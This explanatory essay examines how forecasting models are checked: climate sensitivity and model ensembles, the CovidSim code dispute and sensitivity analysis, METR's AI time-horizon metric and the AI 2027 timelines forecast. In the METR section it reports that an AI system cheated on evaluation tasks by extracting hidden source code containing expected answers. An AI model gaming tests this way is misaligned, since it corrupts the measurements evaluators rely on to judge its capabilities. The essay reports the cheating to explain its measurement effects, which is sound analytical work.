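RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". This seems fair for global temperature projections that passed both tests, but less so for those from the 1970s in which errors cancelled. The ten are the relevant count for someone who planned a sea wall from the original projections, and the 14 for someone who wants to know whether the physics was right.

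The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, later extended the temperature comparison to 2020 for a selection of these projections. Its chart *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* shows them beside observed temperatures. The corrected comparisons still stop at 2017, and neither version tests regional rainfall.

### Models that ran too hot

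The models in CMIP6, the sixth round of the comparison project, had sensitivities from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC also used past warming and evidence from ancient climates, and judged the true value very likely to be between 2 and 5 °C and probably between 2.5 and 4 °C. A few of the high-sensitivity models projected 2.5 to 3 °C of warming under emissions that were supposed to keep it well below 2 °C.

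*Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes how scientists replaced formulas one at a time to find the cause of the models' high climate sensitivity. They concluded that it probably came from more realistic representations of clouds. These models also simulated the present climate better than older ones. The old cloud formulas may have had errors that cancelled others, or the new ones may be better for today's climate but respond wrongly to warming. Replacing formulas one at a time can't always distinguish these explanations, and the replies to the holism argument don't answer this point.

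For its main temperature projections, the IPCC weighted the models by how well they had reproduced recent warming, instead of simply averaging them. It combined the result with a simple model set to the assessed climate sensitivity. Suppose five models project 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 4.2 and 4.5 °C, for a plain average of 3.4 °C. If the last two simulated much faster warming than was observed in recent decades, and an assessor gives each a fifth of the normal weight, the average falls to about 3.0 °C.

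Weighting like this works best if no centre tuned its model to recent warming. If a centre did tune to it, perhaps by using strong aerosol cooling to offset a high climate sensitivity, its model could keep its full weight. A model could lose most of its weight because its centre saved the warming record for an independent test. An assessor therefore needs to know how each centre tuned its model.

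A model that warms too fast may still be adequate for other purposes. To study rainfall in a world that is 2 °C warmer, for example, scientists can use each model's results from the year it reaches 2 °C of warming. This reduces the effect of warming too fast, but not the effect of errors in how the model simulates rainfall. Williams and Grant (2024) go further, arguing in *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* that sensitivity is not a good metric for comparing models, because their designs and the conditions they simulate have become so varied.

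More recent work has questioned the low-sensitivity models. According to the newsletter *Climate Sensitivity*, by justdean, Myhre and colleagues found in 2025 that low-sensitivity CMIP6 models did not reproduce the trend in the Earth's energy imbalance from 2001 to 2023. In 2026 Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen used many runs of each model, instead of the single run used in the earlier comparison, and interpreted the same observations differently. Natural variations differ between runs, so a single run might miss the observed trend by chance even if the model is sound. For now, the case against the lowest-sensitivity models is less settled than the case against the highest-sensitivity ones.

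### When related models agree

Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, report general agreement that projections should not depend on a single model. But the available models are not a random sample of all the reasonable ones. Scientists call them an "ensemble of opportunity" because they are whatever models the modelling centres happened to build. The centres also exchange staff, ideas and code, and some enter several versions of the same model.

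Climate models that share components can have similar errors. Hourdin and colleagues show that four models from three centres use the same published formula for falling ice crystals. They also describe errors that persist across many models, where choosing the majority result would give the wrong answer. Examples are a false second band of tropical rain in the Pacific and water that is too warm in the eastern tropical oceans.

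Correlation between models' errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging. Suppose that each of 30 models has a typical error of 1 °C. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.18 °C. If any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is 0.72 °C, about the same as for two independent models. An analyst who assumed independence and looked only at the spread of the 30 results would estimate the average's error at about 0.13 °C. Adding more related models would lower that estimate but hardly improve the average.

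Models can safely share a well-tested principle such as the conservation of energy, but it is risky for them to share assumptions with little independent support, such as the value of a poorly measured cloud parameter. Hourdin and colleagues therefore want modelling centres to keep using different formulas and tuning methods. If every centre tuned to the same targets, the models would agree more closely, which "would not reduce the uncertainty but only hide it".

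Evidence from outside the models is more useful, although it is rarely fully independent of them. The Earth's temperature during the last ice age provides one estimate of climate sensitivity. In 2024, Cooper and colleagues corrected that estimate for the geographic pattern of the cooling, which affects how strongly clouds respond, and got a range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C, as justdean reports. Scientists use climate models to calculate such corrections, so an error that all those models make in simulating clouds could affect this estimate too.

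## The CovidSim epidemic model: correct code and uncertain forecasts

Climate scientists can compare dozens of models and check projections from decades ago, but in March 2020 the British government had only days to decide how to respond to COVID-19. It relied partly on a simulation from Imperial College London, now known as CovidSim. On 16 March, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) forecast about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Within about ten days the country was in lockdown. When Imperial released the code, programmers attacked its quality, and the argument over lockdown became partly about software.

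### A simulated population

CovidSim uses census data on people's ages and households to create an artificial population, and assigns people to schools and workplaces. Infected people can infect others at home, at school, at work or in the wider community, where people who live close together are more likely to meet.

Ferguson and colleagues adapted the program from a model of pandemic influenza, so they had to supply new values for the coronavirus. Two of these matter most for the death toll. They set R0, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions, at 2.4, and the share of infected people who die at 0.9%. They also calibrated the early spread of infection to match the deaths recorded by 14 March.

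The forecasts depended on the policy:

| Policy in Great Britain (R0 = 2.4) | Forecast deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households and distance the over-70s for a few months | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine their households and distance everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| The same suppression measures, with schools and universities closed | 8,700–39,000 |

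The suppression figures cover two years. Distancing and closures switch on when the number of new intensive-care patients in a week passes a trigger, and the ranges include results for triggers from 60 to 400 patients.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure for the first row. Suppose that people mix at random and that a fraction z of them eventually catch the virus. Over the whole epidemic, each person has on average R0 × z contacts that could infect them, and the chance of escaping them all is e^(−R0 × z). So

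z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z).

For R0 = 2.4, z is about 0.88. If 0.9% of those infected die, a population of 65 million loses about 515,000 people. A programming mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the forecast of half a million deaths. The inputs could still be wrong, since both calculations use the same ones. Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the fatality rate, and that range alone allows for about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

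### The dispute over the code

In April 2020 Imperial published a cleaned-up version of the program, not the original. *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020), by a pseudonymous former Google engineer, was one widely read attack. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge lists the main complaints in Communications of the ACM: the code had few comments, the original was supposedly a single file of 15,000 lines, some assumptions were hidden in the program, and runs with the same settings could give different results. *So the real scandal is*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes another complaint, that Ferguson had relied on undocumented, 13-year-old influenza code.

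Old, untidy code can still be correct. Wooldridge calls most of these complaints superficial, meaning that they concern how the software looks rather than what it does. The lack of tests is more serious, because without them the developers had no routine way to catch mistakes.

The differing runs caused the most argument. CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. A computer generates these from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed and inputs should give identical results, but they didn't always. One apparent reason was that when several processors shared the work of setting up the population, the same person could end up in a different household or school each time. In a reply copied to the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, a developer described the resulting runs as statistically equivalent and said that a small change to the code would make them identical.

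The other cause was a bug. According to a reader's comment on the blog post *Quiz* (2020), a feature added during the rewrite let users save a population and reload it later, but using it made the program set its seed twice. The run then used different random numbers from an uninterrupted one. The commenter says the developers fixed the bug within two days of the report.

*Quiz* distinguishes exact repeatability from statistical repeatability. Two people who each roll a die a thousand times get different sequences but nearly the same average, and neither has made a mistake. Early chance events can still make two runs of an epidemic model look very different on a graph. If infections double every five days and one run happens to start with twice as many infections, it stays five days ahead. On the steep part of the curve, it has twice as many deaths on any given day, even if the final tolls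 are almost equal.

So the differing runs were weak evidence against the forecasts. They did make debugging harder, because programmers struggle to find out why a run failed if they can't repeat it exactly. A simple test comparing runs with saved and unsaved populations would have caught the seeding bug.

### What the reproduction established

Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then reran the calculations for CODECHECK, a project that checks whether other people can reproduce published computations. CODECHECK (2020) issued its certificate on 29 May. Eglen's output files matched those that Ferguson had generated with the new code. Most numbers differed from those in the published report by less than 5%. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* attributes the differences to changes in the code, slightly different population files and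 averaging over ten runs, whereas the March report had used a single run for each result.

Eglen's check showed that someone else could get the published numbers, which some had doubted, but not that the numbers were right. The coffee program with the wrong sign would also pass such a check, because it gives the same wrong temperature on any computer. Eglen also used the rewritten program and scripts that Ferguson had supplied, and the University of Cambridge notes that his check did not review the epidemiology.

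To verify the code, a tester could remove the households, schools and workplaces, let everyone mix at random and set R0 to 2.4. The simulated epidemic should then infect about 88% of a large population. A mistake in the infection routine would probably change that percentage, whereas rerunning the original scripts would only repeat the mistake.

The game developer John Carmack ran automatic analysis tools on the CovidSim code and said that it did better than much modern code. He and others found bugs, but mostly in parts of the program that the runs didn't use. Such tools are good at finding faults like misuse of memory, but they can't check whether a formula for infection is the intended one.

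Validation would require comparing the model with a real epidemic. People often confuse this with verification or reproducibility. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran CovidSim with the information available in March 2020. A one-paragraph NHS summary of their paper calls the model "independently validated and verified". But an independent group that runs Imperial's code also reproduces any errors in it, so agreement with Imperial's results is mainly evidence of reproducibility.

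### Which inputs drove the forecasts

Peter Coveney of University College London led a larger study, which used the existing code to test how much its forecasts depended on uncertain inputs. The University of Amsterdam (2020) reports that the team ran CovidSim 6,000 times on a supercomputer with slightly different inputs. This method, called *sensitivity analysis*, measures how much of the spread in a model's output comes from each input.

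In an invented example, a modeller is unsure about two inputs, each with two equally likely values, and gets these forecasts:

| | Cases isolate quickly | Cases isolate slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing works well | 10,000 deaths | 14,000 deaths |
| Distancing works poorly | 30,000 deaths | 50,000 deaths |

The average is 26,000 deaths. To find the effect of distancing, the modeller averages across each row and gets 12,000 and 40,000, each 14,000 from the overall average. For isolation, the column averages are 20,000 and 32,000, each 6,000 from the overall average. The *variance* measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. In thousands of deaths, distancing contributes 14² = 196 and isolation 6² = 36 to a total variance of 248. Distancing therefore accounts for 79% of the variance and isolation for 15%. These shares are called first-order Sobol indices. The remaining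 6% comes from an interaction, because slow isolation adds more deaths when distancing works poorly.

CovidSim has 940 inputs, although many, such as the vaccination settings, were not in use. Edeling and Crommelin explain that the team considered 60 of them and narrowed these to 19 in a series of trials. Testing every combination of three values for each of the 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. The team instead used a method that tries extra values only for inputs that turn out to matter, which took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

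In the stricter scenario, with R0 at 2.4 and a trigger of 60 intensive-care patients, the March report forecast 8,700 deaths. The average across Coveney's runs was nearly twice that forecast, and some unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many deaths as the report. In the looser scenario, with R0 at 2.6 and a trigger of 400, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200 days.

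Three inputs caused about half the variance in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. They were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before cases began to isolate, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). The latent period mattered mainly at the start.

The team also measured how much the model magnified uncertainty. They divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, so that quantities in different units, such as days and deaths, could be compared. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs. For the forecast deaths, it averaged 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so the model roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first and doubled it in the second.

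Some magnification is natural in an epidemic. If each infected person infects 10% more people than expected, there are about 2.6 times as many new infections as expected after ten rounds (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). Even a program with no errors would show this magnification, so the factor of three is not a sign of bad code, though it is a good reason not to give ministers a single number.

The shares depend on which inputs the team varied and how widely. An input that stays fixed contributes nothing to the spread, however uncertain it is. This also affects AI forecasts that treat some parameters as certain. Coveney's team held R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario, but changing them made a large difference to the results.

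Despite this spread, neither scenario's range matched the recorded deaths well, and the stricter scenario's range was clearly too low. The simulated epidemic also started too late. These errors count against the published forecasts, but they are a poor test of the model's structure because Britain's actual restrictions followed neither scenario. As with the old climate projections, a fairer test would rerun the model using what actually happened as input.

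Tuning CovidSim to the recorded deaths would not remove the uncertainty in its forecasts either. Using another simulation, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) found in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* that several sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care patients but very different numbers of immune people. For instance, 40,000 deaths could result from 10 million infections at a fatality rate of 0.4% or 4.4 million at 0.9%. The second case leaves far more people for the next wave to infect.

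### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Nobody can check the forecast of 510,000 deaths against an outcome, because it was for an epidemic without restrictions, and the government imposed restrictions, partly because of the forecast. One would expect a low death toll afterwards whether the forecast was right and people acted on it, or the forecast was far too high.

Ferguson and colleagues described the scenario as unlikely from the start, since people would probably change their behaviour even without being told to. The figure therefore did not estimate what would have happened without a lockdown, and subtracting the real toll from it does not give the number of lives the lockdown saved. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, added a small behavioural response to a simpler model and found that it could delay the peak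 by up to 50%.

A forecaster could try to allow for how people will react to the forecast. Suppose that 500,000 people would die if nobody reacted, and that every 100,000 deaths in a published forecast leads people to prevent 50,000. A forecast of 500,000 then results in 250,000 deaths, half the number predicted. A forecast of 333,000 leads people to prevent about 167,000 deaths, so about 333,000 die and the forecast is accurate. But the forecaster can only find that number by knowing how people will respond, and nobody knew that in March 2020. A forecaster who wants to save lives may also prefer to publish the higher number, since it leads to fewer deaths.

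Critics claimed that Sweden, which had light restrictions, had far fewer deaths than the model implied. This is a reasonable objection to treating the unmitigated scenario as the only alternative to lockdown, but it is weaker evidence against the model itself, because Swedes could also choose to stay at home.

### Was it good enough to compare policies?

CovidSim's defenders can say that it only had to be adequate for ranking policies. Ferguson and colleagues claimed that the relative effectiveness of policies barely changed when they varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 or the fatality rate from 0.25% to 1%. This is easy to believe for the fatality rate, because halving it roughly halves the deaths under every policy. The fatality rate therefore cancels when policies are compared, as the constant did in the ratios of blood damage in the FDA's pump study.

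An error in the assumed effectiveness of distancing doesn't cancel when the scenarios are compared. If distancing works less well than assumed, deaths rise under suppression but not in the unmitigated scenario. Coveney's team found that this was one of the inputs that affected the forecasts most, so the defence needs a further check. Multiplying the 8,700 deaths forecast in the stricter scenario by five or six gives about 50,000, still far below the 250,000 forecast under the best mitigation policy. The main conclusion, that strict suppression would lead to many fewer deaths than mitigation, therefore holds across the uncertainty that the team tested. This doesn't show that the benefits of suppression outweighed its harms, because Ferguson and colleagues left out the economic and social effects.

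Finer comparisons between policies are less reliable, and some depend on the goal. Adding school closures to the best mitigation policy reduced the forecast peak demand for intensive-care beds, but it also lowered the share of deaths prevented from 49% to about 30%, a difference of roughly 100,000 deaths. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, their simulations had more deaths in later waves when restrictions fell on younger people. The final toll under mitigation depended mainly on the ages of those infected, not on their number (BMJ, 2020).

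Later work gives this result some support. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a modelling study of 74 countries that used data from 2020 to 2022, estimated that closures increased deaths in the United Kingdom by 7% but reduced them in most other settings. This study also simulated what would have happened if schools had stayed open, so the support comes from another model, though this one was fitted to real data.

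Under suppression, school closures had the opposite effect in CovidSim, cutting forecast deaths from 85,000 to 8,700 at the lowest trigger. This benefit depended on the assumption that children pass on the virus as much as adults do. Ferguson and colleagues had also set contacts in schools at twice the level elsewhere, to reproduce how many children caught influenza in past pandemics. If children spread the coronavirus less readily, the closures would achieve less. Critics of the old influenza code were right to worry about what the model had inherited, but checking this assumption required studying infections in children.

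## METR's time horizon: the data that AI forecasts are tested against

Epidemiologists could compare CovidSim's forecasts with recorded deaths, but AI progress has no such obvious count. Many AI forecasters therefore predict the *time horizon*, a measure that the research nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of about 12 hours. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart of time horizons obsessively.

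Forecasters fit their models to the points on this chart and check their forecasts against new points. But each point is an estimate from a statistical model, so if a forecast and the chart disagree, the error may be in the chart.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Version 1.1 of the measure, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one-second questions to problems that take a person more than 20 hours. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*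 that 29% of the tasks have no valid human times. For these, METR uses an expert's estimate.

Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to assuming that

odds of success = (h / t)^β.

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Odds of 4 mean four successes for every failure, or a success rate of 80%.

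Suppose an AI system passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to ¼, a factor of 16, while the tasks become 16 times as long, so β is 1. The odds reach 1 when tasks are four times as long as 30 minutes, so the system's 50% horizon is 2 hours. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Another system could have the same 50% horizon with a β of 0.5, but its 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes. With real data, no curve fits every task, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable.

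A 50% success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people need for a task, not how long a system can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

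### What the number depends on

This calculation depends on which tasks METR chooses, how long they take humans, which software tools METR gives the AI system, and how it scores the results. METR also assumes that the probability of success follows a logistic curve as task length increases, and that the time a task takes humans is a reasonable guide to how difficult it is for an AI system.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported what happened when one of its analysts varied several of these choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting program, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates the horizon. The correction cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

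Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. The analyst changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent systems |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others |
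| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent systems |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | Down roughly 25–40% for Opus 4.6 |

The 40% drop came almost entirely from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.6, told METR that it had not trained the system on any of the public tasks.

The correction for noise matters because the task lengths are imprecise. The analyst found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

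These reductions overlap, so they can't be added together, and not every correction lowers the result. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

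METR's analyst considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It often makes the confidence interval extend from half the estimate to double the estimate.

### Three doubling times from one table

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually describe the trend by its doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting dates. The last two columns below show what each implies if growth continues at that rate from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon.

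| Systems released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,570 hours |

These horizons range from less than two weeks to about nine months of full-time work. A later starting date may capture a real acceleration, but it also leaves fewer systems to fit, so a few unusual results can change the trend.

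The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's original 170 tasks and 131 days with the new tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the AI systems have not changed.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. This is why doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. But a percentage error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, METR might have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

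Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling of the time horizon reflects the same gain in ability. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time it takes people with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best systems' horizons passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of their rapid growth in that period may reflect only a small improvement in ability. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

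### When AI systems outgrow the tasks

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours.

An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose the longest tasks take 8 hours, and a system passes 90% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks. The formula gives a horizon of 8 hours if the system passes 50% of its attempts at the 8-hour tasks, 15 hours if it passes 60%, and 46 hours if it passes 70%. With 20 attempts at the 8-hour tasks, two more successes would raise the horizon from 15 hours to 46. The added hours come entirely from extending the curve beyond the longest tasks tested.

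Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. The confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, could not tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

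Cheating then made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public system it had evaluated with the same basic setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
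|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still judged, partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far ahead of other systems. That is a reasonable way to assess one system, but a forecaster can't then use the judgment as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

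METR has since moved towards harder tasks. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

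### Do the tasks stand for real work?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and software can check the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such tasks are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace human workers. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The original paper had already listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, including that none involves working with other agents and that mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is far too low for reliable work and that the chart covers only software.

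METR accepts much of this. In January, one of the measure's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. METR says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR did find similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

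AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

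METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts much higher rates, about 70% on a three-hour task and 60% on a six-hour one. This comparison is rough because OpenAI uses its own AI systems. It also mixes two ways of counting hours. METR's times come from people new to a project, such as freelance contractors, and an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's hours are expert hours and each equals ten of METR's, the same curve predicts 37% and 28%, which are within the ranges OpenAI observed. The gap might mean that METR's tasks are too clean, or only that the two organisations measure human time differently.

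Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is too large for that explanation. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, so even a tenfold difference in human speed would leave a three- to fourfold gap. However, Naam inferred the benchmark-based estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR did not measure them. He also adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

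His stronger evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. A constant difference between expert and newcomer hours would not change the growth rate. But five months is a short period, and an 80% horizon is sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks.

An AI system with a low success rate can still be useful, because people can correct its work. Naam reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably caused most of the acceleration, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

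### Could these data reject a forecast?

As with the blood pump, a comparison can reveal an error in a forecast only if the error is larger than the uncertainty of the measurement. Suppose two forecasts start from the same horizon, with doubling times of four and seven months. After a year, the faster forecast is 2.4 times as high as the slower one. A measurement accurate to within a factor of two could only just distinguish them. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 5.5 times the estimate, and the two forecasts would take 23 months to differ by that much. Forecasts with doubling times of four and five months would take 20 months to differ even by a factor of two.

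The tasks would become too easy long before then. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, even the forecast with the seven-month doubling time passes METR's 16-hour limit in about three months. A useful test therefore needs longer tasks, preferably ones on which METR has timed people.

Fitting a trend to many AI systems tests growth better than any single horizon, since some errors cancel, but the result can still depend on the tasks. On the January 2026 task set, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which rules out a steady doubling every 196 days. On the original set, the interval is 129 to 211 days, which includes 196.

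Forecasts about real work are also uncertain because the benchmark may be ahead of practice. If Naam's factor of 33 is right, it is about five doublings ahead, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. A forecaster could predict every point on METR's chart correctly and still be 20 months too early about AI research at a real company. If the gap is widening, as Naam believes, the error would be larger. Researchers could narrow this uncertainty by timing experienced staff and newcomers on the same sample of a company's own tasks, then running the AI systems on those tasks.

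## The AI 2027 timelines model

METR's time horizons supplied the data for one of the most widely read forecasts of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon become superintelligent. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. The group also published the research behind the story, including a simulation of when an AI company would first have a *superhuman coder*. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its computing budget.

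In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. This is a weaker claim than it may sound, because the most likely year can come well before the median if a forecast has a long tail. In Lifland's May 2025 update of the model, the most likely year was 2027 but the median was February 2029, because a tenth of the simulations ran past 2052.

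### Two ways to get a date

Lifland and Jurkovic call their simpler method *time-horizon extension*. It starts from the 80% horizon of the best public AI system in early 2025, estimates the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, and works out how long it will take to get from one to the other. Lifland used these inputs:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | none (fixed) |
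| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. The program draws a random value for each input that has a range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats the process thousands of times. The median forecast is the date by which half the simulations have produced a superhuman coder. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) put the program at about 300 lines of code.

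The program also randomly samples the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Raising the horizon from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16.3 doublings, which is 73 months if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months and 37 if it starts there and shrinks. Jurkovic thought a horizon of six weeks would be enough. That takes about 10 doublings, or 45 months with a constant doubling time and 29 with a shrinking one.

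These are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model assumes that AI systems will increasingly speed up AI research, so the same progress takes less calendar time. With every input at Lifland's median, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if doublings get shorter and in September 2028 if they don't. The overall median was August 2027.

Lifland put more weight on the second method, *benchmarks and gaps*. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. The forecasters estimate when AI systems will score 1.5 on it, roughly what they think the best human could achieve in eight hours. They then add the months needed to cross a series of gaps between this benchmark and real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates:

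| Gap (median, in months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| No automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 74.6 |

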